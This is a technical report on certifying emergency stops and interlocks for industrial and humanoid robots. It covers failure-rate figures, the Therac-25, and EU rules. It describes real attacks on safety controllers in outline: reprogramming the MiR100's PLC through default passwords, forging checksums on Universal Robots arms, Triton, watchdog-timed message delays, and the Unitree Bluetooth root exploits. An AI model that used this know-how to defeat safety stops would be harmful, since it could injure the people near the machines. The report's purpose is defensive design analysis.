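*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), by Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens, gives the figures for an emergency stop that Siemens publishes as a worked example. The emergency stop consists of a button, a safety PLC with its input and output modules, and two contactors that perform a category 0 stop. The table shows each part's PFH<sub>D</sub> under ISO 13849-1 and under IEC 62061, a parallel standard with its own calculation method.

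| Part of the chain | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (button) | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation (safety PLC and modules) | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction (two contactors) | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

The parts' failure rates add up because a dangerous failure in any part defeats the stop. By the ISO method, the chain fails dangerously once in about 136 million hours, or about 15,500 years, which is well within level e. A company running 1,000 such machines day and night could expect one dangerous failure every 15 or 16 years. For that failure to cause harm, someone would also have to need the stop before anyone noticed the fault.

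The IEC method gives about 9,200 years for the same equipment. The two methods differ by a factor of five for the contactors and almost eight for the button, so the totals are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates. They still let an engineer compare two designs and see which part to improve. By the ISO figures, for example, the PLC and its modules account for about two-thirds of the risk.

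### The Therac-25

A safety analysis can also produce a very small failure probability by leaving something out. In March 1983, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) analysed the safety of the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. The analysis estimated the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal.

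*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces the machine's history to two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. The makers had built both by adding a computer to an older machine for convenience. The Therac-20 kept its own protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which worked without the computer. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer from the start, gave the software more of the responsibility for safety, and decided not to duplicate all the old interlocks in hardware.

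One of the software errors appeared only when an operator typed quickly. The machine's turntable put different equipment in the path of the beam for electrons and for X-rays. According to the engineering magazine Create Digital, if an operator selected X-rays by mistake and switched to electrons within the eight seconds the machine took to set itself up, the turntable would be in the wrong position when the beam came on.

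The Therac-20 contained the same error. When it occurred, a fuse in the hardware interlock blew and the patient was unharmed. The interlock protected patients from the error but also kept it hidden. AECL reused software from earlier models in the Therac-25, and its quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that this included some Therac-20 routines. Years of safe treatment on the older machine were little evidence that the software was safe, because the hardware had kept software errors from harming patients.

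The 1983 analysis could not have revealed the problem because it assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and left out any that remained. It counted computer failures only when they came from faulty components or random disturbances. AECL seems to have trusted the result. In early 1986, it told hospitals in Yakima and Tyler, where patients had been injured, that the machine could not have given an overdose. The Tyler hospital put its machine back into service, and a second patient there received an overdose three weeks after the first.

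AECL later repeated the analysis with a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour for every kind of software fault. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, an account of this review, a single rate for all software faults is hard to justify. An outside consultant then inspected the code that controlled the beam's energy and scanning. The consultant found no way for it to go wrong, but the code was too complicated for the inspection to give much confidence, so AECL added interlocks that worked independently of the computer. Leveson and Turner observe that fixing each software flaw as it was found had not made the machine safe.

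The Therac-25 accidents did not involve an attacker, but an attacker with host access can deliberately produce any command that a programming error could produce by accident. An interlock that works independently of the computer blocks the command in either case. The fuse in the Therac-20 worked even though nobody had predicted the particular error, which is a great advantage against attackers because they look for unpredicted errors.

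### An attacker does not fail at random

The calculation behind PFH<sub>D</sub> treats failures as random events that occur at a constant rate. ISO (2026), a technical report, provides more flexible formulas based on Markov models. These also assume constant rates, and the ISO draft leaves it to users to check that the assumption fits their system. The assumption fits a contactor in the middle of its service life fairly well, but it doesn't fit a person who deliberately disables the light curtain.

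Suppose an attacker has safety-engineering access to the Siemens chain and deletes the instruction that opens the contactors when somebody presses the button. Pressing the button will then do nothing, even though every component still works and the calculated PFH<sub>D</sub> is still 7.35 × 10⁻⁹. The redundant circuits in the PLC don't help, because both run the altered program and produce the same result. The diagnostics detect at least 99% of dangerous hardware faults in the button and contactors, but they miss this change because no hardware has failed.

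An attacker with physical access can get a similar result by running wires around both contactors, which leaves the motor permanently connected to its supply. When the PLC signals a stop, both contactors open and their auxiliary contacts correctly show this, but current still reaches the motor through the wires. Regular tests of the whole function, in which a technician presses the button and watches the machine, would reveal both the wires and the altered program, but they would miss a change made after the test.

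An attacker is the extreme case of a common cause of failure. The checklist in ISO 13849-1 covers events such as surges and contamination, and a score of 65 means that these events are unlikely to disable both channels. An attacker who can disable one of two identical channels can disable both, as with the warehouse robot's two scanners. Using a different technology in each channel would make this harder, but the checklist does not require it. ISO (2023) excludes specific measures for physical and computer security from the standard's scope, but acknowledges that security problems can affect safety functions.

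A safety circuit can therefore have a high performance level and weak protection against intruders. A simple relay circuit at level c protects less well against worn contacts than a safety PLC at level e, but it has no data connection, so somebody who breaks into the factory's network can't alter it. The PLC may accept new programs over that network, which would make it more vulnerable to a remote attacker.

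### How far away the light curtain must be

Even a working interlock needs time to stop the machine, and a person who has broken the light beam keeps walking. ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance between the curtain and the danger as

*S* = *KT* + *C*,

where *K* is the speed at which a person approaches, *T* is the time from the broken beam to standstill, and *C* is an allowance for how far someone can reach before the curtain detects them. The standard sets *K* at 1,600 mm/s for a walking person and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching hand or arm.

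If the machine takes 0.5 s to stop, a person walking at 1,600 mm/s covers 1,600 × 0.5 = 800 mm in that time, so the light curtain has to be at least 800 mm away, plus an allowance. For a curtain that detects objects of *d* mm or more, the allowance is 8(*d* − 14) mm. With *d* = 30, this adds 128 mm, for a total of 928 mm.

An attacker who can't prevent the stop may still be able to delay it. In an extra 0.2 s, a person walks another 320 mm, two and a half times the 128 mm allowance. The allowance is already needed because a hand may go that far through the curtain before a beam detects it. Someone who walks straight in from 800 mm away reaches the machine after half a second, and it keeps moving for another 0.2 s.

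The delay could come from the drive in a category 1 stop or from a network between the evaluation and the reaction. Ding and colleagues measured such a network in a test cell, where a safety PLC sends the stop command to a robot by radio. The messages normally take 30 to 39 ms. A watchdog timer waits up to 192 ms for a valid message before it stops the robot. An attacker who holds back each message for slightly less than that could delay the stop by up to 153 ms more than usual without triggering the watchdog. In that time, a person could walk another 245 mm.

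A designer can remove this opportunity by using the full 192 ms to calculate the distance, so that the distance already allows for the attacker's delay. This step is easy to overlook. Ding and colleagues recommend adding up the worst cases and give a worst-case response of about 1.1 s for their cell. Their figures add up to 1.12 s with the usual radio delay, but 1.27 s with the watchdog's limit.

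The radio messages also carry a sequence number and a checksum, which is calculated from the content and reveals transmission errors. These protect well against interference. But the checksum uses no secret key, so an attacker who knows the connection's settings can calculate a valid one for a forged message. If the button is instead wired to a safety relay, an attacker has to get to the wire to delay or forge its signal.

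### What the newest rules require

ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, changed in 2025. ISO (2025) lists clearer requirements for functional safety among the main changes to Part 2, which covers complete robot installations. Functional safety means the reliability of the control functions that keep people safe. The standard now has separate clauses for functions such as speed monitoring, monitored standstill and the restart interlock, and a mandatory annex of about 22 pages specifies how well safety functions must perform. Manufacturers therefore have less freedom to decide what counts as a safety function and how reliable it should be.

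The 2025 edition also incorporated the rules for people and robots sharing a workspace, and it avoids the term "collaborative robot". Only a whole application can be collaborative, because a robot arm that is safe to touch becomes dangerous when it holds a knife. This matters for robots that choose their own tools, since changing the tool can invalidate a safety assessment even if nobody alters the interlock.

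Cybersecurity is new in this edition, which covers it "to the extent that it applies" in a clause that takes up less than one of the document's more than 220 pages. A short clause can still impose many requirements by referring to other standards, but the contrast with the 22 pages on reliability shows that the field has made much more progress on accidents than on attacks.

The European Union's machinery regulation is more direct, requiring manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data "against accidental or intentional corruption", along with the hardware through which someone could reach that software. Where the risks warrant it, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. The machine must also identify the software it needs to operate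 safely and record any change to it. Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta* points out that the record must include authorised changes. This is sensible because changes made by an attacker with a technician's password would appear authorised.

Two provisions are directly relevant to robots with AI planners. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules where this could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A control system that develops its own behaviour must also not take the machine beyond its "defined task and movement space". A manufacturer could hardly guarantee this through the planner's training alone. For the movement space, a fence, a light curtain and a separate speed limit would be much easier to defend to an inspector. Keeping the robot to its defined task is harder, because contactors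 can't detect which package it is carrying.

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that several manufacturers' associations asked for the cybersecurity requirements to wait until 11 December 2027, when a separate EU law on the security of digital products takes full effect. They argued that the technical standards would come too late and estimated that compliance would cost more than one million euros per platform. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed a delay, arguing that companies had known about the requirements for years. The date has not moved. An amendment in July 2026 changed which law governs AI in machines, but EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that it left the January date in place and that the detailed requirements for high-risk AI will follow by August 2028.

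Words such as "adequately" and "reasonably foreseeable" are open to interpretation, and a new standard, EN 50742, should make them more precise. According to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, the standard was at the final vote in October 2026. Under it, manufacturers identify the software, data and connections that each safety function depends on, estimate what an attacker could do with them, and assign the function a security level from 0, for completely isolated networks, to 3. The measures include closing unused ports, requiring strong authentication for safety settings, and starting only software digitally signed by the manufacturer. If the safety controls detect altered data, the machine must enter a safe state.

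This security level is separate from the performance level. The measures protect less against insiders than against outsiders, because a technician with valid credentials can pass an authentication check and choose a dangerous setting. EN 50742 will not cover machines installed before its publication, many of which will run for another 20 years.

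## Attacks on programmable safety controllers

Researchers have reprogrammed a robot's safety PLC so that the robot no longer stopped for obstacles, and in 2017 attackers took over the safety controllers of a working petrochemical plant.

### Relays, safety PLCs and networked stops

An attacker with host access on the computer that plans a robot arm's movements may be able to interfere with the arm's emergency stop button, depending on how the button's signal reaches the motors.

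In a hard-wired circuit, the button's contacts carry the current that holds a relay closed, and the relay supplies the coils of the contactors. The attacker can move the arm dangerously until someone presses the button, but can't stop the button from working without physical access, because the circuit has no program or settings. The circuit also fails safe. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* confirms that a cut wire immediately stops the company's arms.

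A safety PLC gets its program from an engineering workstation, an ordinary computer on which a technician writes the logic and loads it over a cable or network. An attacker who controls the planning computer can't alter the PLC directly, but if that computer shares a network with the PLC, the attacker can try to imitate the workstation and load a new program. Whether this works depends on what the PLC requires before it accepts a program, such as a password, a signature or a turned key. An attacker who controls the workstation itself can usually reprogram the PLC, since the workstation has the necessary software and often the credentials.

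Some machines send the stop signal as a message over a network that also carries ordinary traffic. Universal Robots lists the fields in the messages that a safety PLC sends to its arms. One field is 0 for an emergency stop and 1 for no stop, and another selects manual or automatic operation. An attacker who controls a device that relays these messages can't use it to change the PLC's program, and if they block the messages, the watchdog timer stops the arm. But if they can calculate a valid checksum, they can change the 0 to a 1, and the arm will keep moving even though the button and the PLC both work correctly.

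### The MiR100

The MiR100 is a wheeled robot that carries goods around factories. Its laser scanners report to a safety PLC, which cuts the power to the motors if something is too close. Taurer, Breiling and colleagues (2019) describe in *Case study* how they disabled this protection remotely.

The robot ran its own Wi-Fi hotspot with a default password. Anyone who joined it could reach every device inside the robot, including the PLC. The PLC's password for loading new programs was also the default. The researchers copied the PLC's program, changed it to ignore the scanners and loaded it back. *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) reports that the robot then still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them. The same method could disable the emergency stop. Robots of this kind carry up to 250 kg, so a collision could injure someone badly.

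An owner would have had trouble noticing the change. The security company Alias Robotics points out that navigation still works, because the navigation software gets the scanner readings separately from the PLC. The robot can presumably still plan a route around a pallet, and would behave differently only when somebody stepped in front of it too late for the navigation software to react. Pressing the emergency stop every morning would reveal a program that disabled the button, but not one that ignored only the scanners. A technician would have to test for the second kind by putting an obstacle in the robot's path and checking that the PLC cuts the power.

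Mobile Industrial Robots has given each robot shipped since June 2020 its own PLC password, printed on a sheet that comes with the robot. Its *PSA-007* (2021) tells owners of older robots to change the password themselves. It lists every software version as affected, but the public vulnerability record, MITRE's *RVD#2558* (2020), lists only the MiR100 with version 2.8.1.1 or earlier. Relying on the manufacturer's list is safer, because updating the robot's main software wouldn't necessarily change a password stored in the PLC.

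### Universal Robots' arms

Universal Robots makes arms that can work beside people without a fence. Instead, the arm's software limits its speed, force and working area. The company that installs the arm chooses these limits and protects them with a password.

In 2017, a researcher at the security company IOActive changed a robot arm's safety limits without the password. The company's *Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots* describes the attack, which combined six flaws and needed only a network connection to the arm. One flaw gave the researcher host access to the arm's computer. He then replaced the safety settings file, disabling the emergency buttons and the working area's boundaries, and moved the arm as he liked.

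Installers often write the checksum of the correct settings on the robot so that anyone can compare it with the current checksum. The researcher made the altered file produce the same checksum. Like the checksum in the Siemens radio messages, this one could reveal an accidental change but not a deliberate one.

He developed the attack on the manufacturer's simulator, using the control program from a real robot. The simulated attack is good evidence that the software would accept dangerous settings, but weaker evidence of how the arm's electronics would respond. The possible harm is serious. IOActive cites a study which found that one of the smaller arms could fracture a skull even when moving slowly.

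IOActive reported the flaws in January 2017. Dark Reading's *How to Hack a Robot* says that Universal Robots' May update did not fix them, while SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo Remote Hacking of Industrial Cobots* reports that another manufacturer, Rethink Robotics, had fixed the flaws in its own robots by February. *Universal Robots Robot Controllers*, a 2018 advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covered one of the same flaws: the controller ran commands from anyone who could reach certain network ports. Universal Robots recommended restricting access to the robot, for instance by keeping it off any network it didn't need.

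Colyer's *An experimental security analysis of an industrial robot controller* summarises a 2017 study of one widely used controller. An attacker could edit the files that held its safety limits. The controller encrypted some of its critical files, but derived the keys from information such as the file's own name. It also accepted firmware (the device's built-in software) without a digital signature. Other manufacturers' robots probably had similar problems.

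Universal Robots has since added more protection. Its *Cybersecurity Threat Assessment* says that robots with its newer software, PolyScope X, arrive with network services off, and that separate passwords protect administration, operating modes and safety settings. Its older software, PolyScope 5, still had serious flaws in 2026. In March, the company's *SAFETY NOTICE* (2026) warned that some services kept running when the screen showed them as disabled. In May, its *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) disclosed that anyone who could reach one of the services could run commands on the robot's operating system without a password.

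Version 5.25.1 fixed the flaw disclosed in May, and the company knew of no attacks that had used it. An attack requires the service to be on and reachable, which the company's default settings prevent. But Vera Mens, who found the flaw, told SecurityWeek for *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* that factory networks often have no internal barriers, so a robot may not be difficult to reach. The flaw gives an intruder access to the host, but whether the intruder could then change the safety settings depends on which processor checks the safety password. If only the main computer checks it, an intruder who controls that computer can skip the check.

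### Triton

A petrochemical plant usually has one system that runs the process and another that shuts it down in an emergency, for example when the pressure gets too high. In 2017, attackers installed malware called Triton in the emergency system of a plant in the Middle East. The United States attributes the malware to a Russian government research institute.

The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how the attackers moved through the plant's office and operations networks to its safety system. The security company FireEye, quoted in CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017), found that they had gained remote access to an engineering workstation. From there, they could send programs to the Schneider Electric Triconex safety controllers. CISA's analysis of the malware,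 *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), notes that the controllers did not require the workstation to identify itself.

Two other safeguards should have stopped them. Each controller accepts new programs only when its key switch is in the "program" position, but somebody had left it there. The plant had also connected its safety system to the operations network, which was against standard practice according to Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident*.

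Triton added hidden code to the controller's firmware in memory. The attackers could then send commands to read or change anything in memory and run any program. CISA found that these commands worked in every key position, so turning the key back after the infection would not have blocked them. A full reset would have removed the changes, because they existed only in memory.

The plant shut down in June 2017, and staff thought the safety system had a mechanical fault. It shut down again in August, and this time investigators found Triton. Both times, the plant stopped safely and nobody was hurt.

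Bugs in the malware had caused the controllers to detect an anomaly, which an expert quoted in Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* calls a "mis-compare". Each controller has several processors that run the same program and check that they agree, and Triton seems to have put them out of sync. When CISA tested a version of the malware with the known bugs fixed, the malware could run arbitrary code on the controller. The plant's protection therefore depended on the attackers' mistakes, and a responder to the attack quoted in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attacks Another Victim* says the plant "got lucky".

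The attackers' aim is less certain. They already had access to the system that ran the process and could have used it to shut the plant down, according to Tripwire's *New Triton Attack Framework Targeting ICS Systems*. FireEye concluded that they went on to attack the safety controllers to cause as much damage as possible. DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurance body, says that they had programmed a sequence to destroy the plant. CISA thinks the attackers very likely had a companion tool for disrupting the process, but says that none had come to light. To cause damage, they would have needed some way to disrupt the process, since disabling the safety system causes no harm while the process runs normally.

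Schneider Electric told SecurityWeek that its system had "responded appropriately". That is fair with respect to safety, because the plant would have had no dependable protection against an accident if the controllers had kept running after detecting the anomaly. But when controllers fail closed, an attacker can halt production by disturbing the safety system, without having to control it. These attackers did so even though their malware didn't work properly.

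The June shutdown protected the plant only until staff restarted it. They took it for an ordinary fault, which gave the attackers another two months. After an unexplained safety shutdown, a plant should therefore compare the controller's program and firmware with trusted copies before restarting.

Schneider Electric fixed the weakness in June 2018 with version 11.3 of the controller's software. In 2022, the FBI warned that some plants still used vulnerable older versions. It also reported that after the August shutdown, the attackers broke into a file server to find out how the plant had responded.

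### Keeping the program out of reach

An interlock can resist compromised software only to the extent that the software cannot change the interlock's program or settings, or control its updates. The MiR100 and the petrochemical plant both had safety controllers on separate hardware, but attackers could still reprogram the controllers over a network. Several methods can prevent this, but each relies on something else being secure.

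A physical key switch requires somebody to be at the controller before it accepts a new program, provided that staff turned the key back after the last change. The FBI recommends checking the keys regularly and showing an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a controller is in the program position, though the alarm only helps if the attacker doesn't control those screens. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security adds that staff should remove the key and lock it away.

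Even when the key is carefully managed, the controller is sometimes open to changes. If technicians change the program four times a year and each change takes two hours, it is open about 0.1% of the time. An attacker who tries once at a random moment will almost certainly fail, but one who can stay on the engineering workstation for a few months can wait for the next change.

A unique password blocks attackers who know only the default. It fails if they can find the real password on the workstation or if the controller doesn't check passwords correctly. Critical Start's *OT Security Advisory* (2026) reports that attackers are bypassing authentication on Rockwell Automation controllers through a flaw for which the manufacturer has no patch. Attackers can also change the controllers' passwords to lock operators out, as they did in attacks on US water utilities described in Censys' *2026 State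 of the Internet* (2026). Some of the utilities had to tell customers to boil their water.

With signed logic, the controller runs only programs that carry a valid digital signature. This protects the controller only if the attacker can't use the secret signing key. Later Triconex controllers have this feature, but CISA calls it "not a bulletproof mitigation strategy" because the signing certificates are on the programming workstation. An attacker who controls the workstation can sign a malicious program. Keeping the key on a separate device that a technician must unlock would be better, although an attacker could still trick the technician into signing the wrong program. If the controller checks the signature only when it loads a program, it also won't detect later changes to the program in memory, which Triton could make.

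A separate engineering network keeps attackers in the office or on the factory floor from reaching the safety controllers. It works only if nobody connects it to another network, even briefly. The FBI advises plants never to connect the engineering workstation to any other network and to scan USB drives and discs before using them on it. If other systems need readings from the safety controllers, a one-way gateway can send data out without letting commands in. A forgotten modem that a supplier installed for remote maintenance could still let attackers in.

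The last option is a hard-wired stop that works alongside the safety PLC. On the MiR100, the researchers could disable the emergency stop because it depended on the PLC's program. If the button's contacts had directly interrupted the current to the contactor coils, changing the program would not have disabled the stop. Chemical plants use a mechanical equivalent, the relief valve, which a spring holds shut until the pressure forces it open.

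A hard-wired stop is useful only if stopping is safe and either a switch or spring can detect the hazard or someone is close enough to press the button. Most factories will still want a safety PLC for more complicated rules. But a hard-wired stop is the only one of these measures that still works after an attacker has taken over the PLC, so it is worth having wherever a simple stop could prevent a serious injury.

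### How exposed these controllers are

Surveys of internet-exposed controllers mostly count industrial devices of all kinds, so they only roughly indicate how many safety controllers are exposed. IOActive (2026) cites an April 2026 scan that found 5,219 devices identifying themselves as Rockwell products. Many were on mobile phone networks, which suggests they are at remote sites such as pumping stations. Censys notes that a researcher who finds such a device may be able to warn only the phone company, not the device's operator.

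The number of exposed devices does not seem to be falling. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) found that it stayed about the same in 2025. *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* (Geller, 2026) reported in October that hacking campaigns and published warnings had done little to reduce it.

CISA (2026) warned in April that hackers linked to Iran were altering project files, which contain a controller's program, and falsifying operators' screens at US infrastructure sites. A July update, highlighted by Dataminr, added possible manipulation of safety functions. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) examines the same group. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) explains that the hackers rewrote control and safety logic and weakened alarms. They probably used the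 manufacturers' ordinary engineering software, so their traffic could look like routine maintenance. The altered safety logic may have been in ordinary controllers, which can also run alarms and automatic shutdowns, rather than in certified safety PLCs.

A separate warning in August 2026 does include certified safety PLCs. In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), US agencies urge owners to install updates and disconnect the controllers from the internet wherever possible. Tenable's *Frequently asked questions about the active threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* lists the targeted models, which include the S7-1500 F-series safety controllers. The agencies did not name the attackers. According to Copia's *Reading the Two Summer 2026 PLC Joint Advisories Together*, the attackers have so far done reconnaissance and prepared access for later use, with no confirmed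 changes to the controllers.

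## Robots that are not safe when the power is cut

A hard-wired stop that cuts power makes a robot arm safe because the arm stays still, but it makes a walking robot fall over. The Unitree G1 humanoid weighs 35 kg and stands 1.27 m tall, according to MYBOTSHOP's *G1 User Manual*. If its centre of mass drops by half a metre, the fall releases about 170 joules, roughly two and a half times the robot's kinetic energy when walking at its top speed of 2 m/s.

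In an August 2026 study, Ding and colleagues call this problem the fail-passive gap. Machine safety standards assume a passive safe state, which lasts without energy or computation. A humanoid's safe state is a balanced standstill, which the motors maintain by constantly making small corrections. It lasts only as long as the sensors, motors and control software keep working.

Even a robot in perfect order can't always stop at once. With both feet on the ground it can slow down quickly, but with one foot in the air it first has to put that foot in the right place. In a common simplified model, a robot comes to rest if it steps a distance

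*x* = *v*√(*h*/*g*)

ahead of its centre of mass, where *v* is its speed, *h* the height of its centre of mass and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. If *h* is 0.7 m, the step is 0.27 m at 1 m/s and 0.53 m at 2 m/s. The longer step may be too much for a robot of the G1's size, which would then need several. Halting too abruptly can also push the robot over, so the fastest stop isn't necessarily the safest.

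### The Siemens cell

Ding and colleagues built a work cell for a G1 EDU, the version of the robot sold for research. The robot carries a one-inch cube between two workstations in a 3 m by 1.5 m area. A conveyor closes off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain guards the open side. The curtain and an emergency stop button connect to a safety PLC, which sends the robot a stop message by radio. The cell deliberately has no contactors.

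A program on the robot imitates an industrial controller and runs on an ordinary Linux computer. When it receives the message, it tells Unitree's walking software to halt. The robot also halts if valid messages stop arriving, and it moves again only after an operator confirms that it may.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain reacts | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| PLC's input module passes on the signal | 4 to 10 ms | Configured |
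| PLC runs its program | 15 to 40 ms | Measured |
| Radio message arrives | 30 to 39 ms, or up to 192 ms before the watchdog acts | Measured and configured |
| Robot's program handles the message | 5 to 20 ms | Measured |
| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 0.3 to 1.0 s | Measured |

Established methods can rate everything up to the arrival of the radio message, but not the last two steps, which account for about 80% of the 1.27-second worst case. This cell uses the receiving program and the walking software in place of the two contactors in Siemens' emergency stop. Neither program has a known failure rate, and the Linux computer is not built to safety standards. Ding and colleagues claim no rating for the cell as a whole. They used certified parts for the sensors and the PLC, but have not yet calculated a failure rate for this combination.

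They also tested what happens when the robot loses contact by switching off the radio access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging its network cable and stopping the PLC, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. That is encouraging, but a robot that fell in one stop out of 20 would still pass all 12 trials more than half the time.

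### Two wireless attacks on Unitree robots

The G1 EDU has two onboard computers. According to Weston Robot, a supplier, users can run their own programs on the first but cannot access the second, which controls the robot's operation. In two separate disclosures, researchers showed how to gain administrator rights on the second computer over Bluetooth.

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published the first attack, UniPwn, in September 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that it affected Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. These robots accept Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth. They all used the same encryption keys, and their software would run commands hidden in the settings. An infected robot could find others within Bluetooth range and take them over without anyone's help.

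*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) identifies the G1's main processor as an RK3588, on which one program supervises 26 others. zeulewan's *Hardware*, a user's notes on the G1 EDU, lists the RK3588 board as the locomotion computer. UniPwn therefore seems to have reached the computer that keeps the robot upright. Unitree stopped answering the researchers two months before they published. On 29 September 2025, it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

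Olivier Laflamme disclosed the second attack, UniBLEed, in August 2026. *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) confirms that it can reach the locomotion computer. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) explains that a G1 gave its encrypted key to any nearby device without pairing, and Unitree's cloud service decrypted the key for any logged-in user, even one who didn't own the robot. By using the key and exploiting a memory error in the robot's Bluetooth program, Laflamme could run commands as administrator. A compromised G1 could attack another in the same way, though he tested this with only two robots.

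Unitree added an ownership check to its cloud service in July and early August 2026, so strangers can no longer get a robot's key from it. The flaws on the robot take longer to fix. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a public vulnerability record, lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected, and The Hacker News could not confirm that any version fixes the flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes a second route to administrator rights in the same firmware, for attackers on the robot's network.

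Neither disclosure included a test against a safety stop like the one in the Siemens cell, but it is reasonable to infer that an intruder on the locomotion computer could ignore the stop message. Ding and colleagues don't specify which onboard computer ran their receiving program, but the walking software has to carry out the halt whichever computer it was. If the robot kept walking, the PLC could only send more messages. The light curtain would detect the robot leaving the cell, but would only trigger the same stop message. Laflamme believes that an intruder could also disable collision detection and other safety checks.

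### A separate balance controller

A certified processor used only to bring the robot to a balanced standstill would solve much of the problem. It would serve as the simple controller in a Simplex design. It would have its own motion sensors and sole control of the motors once a stop began, so an intruder on the main computer could trigger a stop but not prevent one.

Balancing is much harder to verify than braking in a straight line, because the right movement depends on the floor, the load and the position of each foot. The robot also has to work out that movement quickly. China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect in April 2027, require the robot to recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 ms, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026).

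Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes changes to the safety system of the company's humanoid, Digit. The first safety controller was outside the robot, and Digit fell over if communication failed. Agility then put a safety PLC on board and added a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to a controlled halt before the power goes off. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the PLC's safety functions meet performance level d. Neither article describes the PLC balancing Digit by itself. Agility kept all these robots behind barriers.

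A separate controller also needs a trustworthy source of updates. *CVE-2026-1442*, a February 2026 entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), warned that someone could alter Unitree's firmware updates and the company's robots would still accept them as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect every model Unitree then sold, although nobody had publicly documented a way to install an altered update without the owner's knowledge. A balance controller that received updates through the same system would have the same weakness.

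### Weaker motors and softer falls

Another approach is to let the robot keep moving but limit the harm it can do. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, so a simple circuit in the motor's drive can cap the torque by limiting the current, without having to calculate how the robot balances. If the cap is a fixed part of the circuit rather than a setting, an intruder can't raise it by changing software.

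The G1's strongest joints produce up to 120 N·m, enough to push with 400 N at the end of a 0.3 m limb. A cap of 40 N·m would reduce that force to about 130 N. But a G1 standing on one bent leg, with its knee 15 cm horizontally from its center of mass, needs about 51 N·m at that knee to stay up, so the cap would make it collapse. Lower limits make more sense for the arms, which the robot needs less for balance. A torque cap doesn't reduce the energy of a fall, which comes from gravity.

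Researchers have worked on controlled falling since at least 2002, when a Japanese group borrowed the term *ukemi* from judo, where it means the technique of falling safely. Ding and colleagues note that this work aims to limit damage from a fall, not to certify a protective stop. A robot that can control how it lands might also avoid landing on someone, but an intruder who controls the software can make it land on a person.

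A robot could avoid falling by kneeling or sitting down before its power is cut. Agility's Digit 5, announced in September 2026, avoids people, stops or sits down when they come close. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes it dropping to its knees as someone comes round a corner. A kneeling robot has a shorter distance to fall, and if it can hold the posture without power, an independent timer could then switch off the motors. Kneeling or sitting down still requires working software. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility designed Digit 5 to work without barriers and uses a software-based safety mechanism to control its response. It adds that legged humanoids remain less predictable near people than similar robots on wheels.

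### Distance and fences

In the Siemens cell's worst case of 1.27 seconds, a person who walks through the light curtain at 1.6 m/s covers about 2.0 m, more than the width of the cell. The robot may also be walking towards the person. In the same time it could cover up to 2.5 m at 2 m/s, or up to 0.64 m at 0.5 m/s, the top speed that China's new standards suggest near people. A speed limit in the walking software helps against accidents, but an intruder on the locomotion computer could presumably remove it.

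A strong fence protects people even if the robot never receives the stop message. It also makes cutting the power an option again, because a robot that falls where nobody can be underneath it damages only itself and its surroundings. A designer could have the PLC send the usual stop message first. If the robot were still moving 1.3 seconds later, a separate receiver, wired to a switch at the battery, would cut the power. An intruder on the robot's computers couldn't override the switch, though jamming the radio might block the command unless the switch also opened when it lost contact.

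This combination is the most convincing protection today against someone who controls the robot's software, but it removes much of the reason to buy a humanoid. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Bloomberg, in an article carried by Claims Journal, that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass walls.

### Predicting whether the robot can still stop

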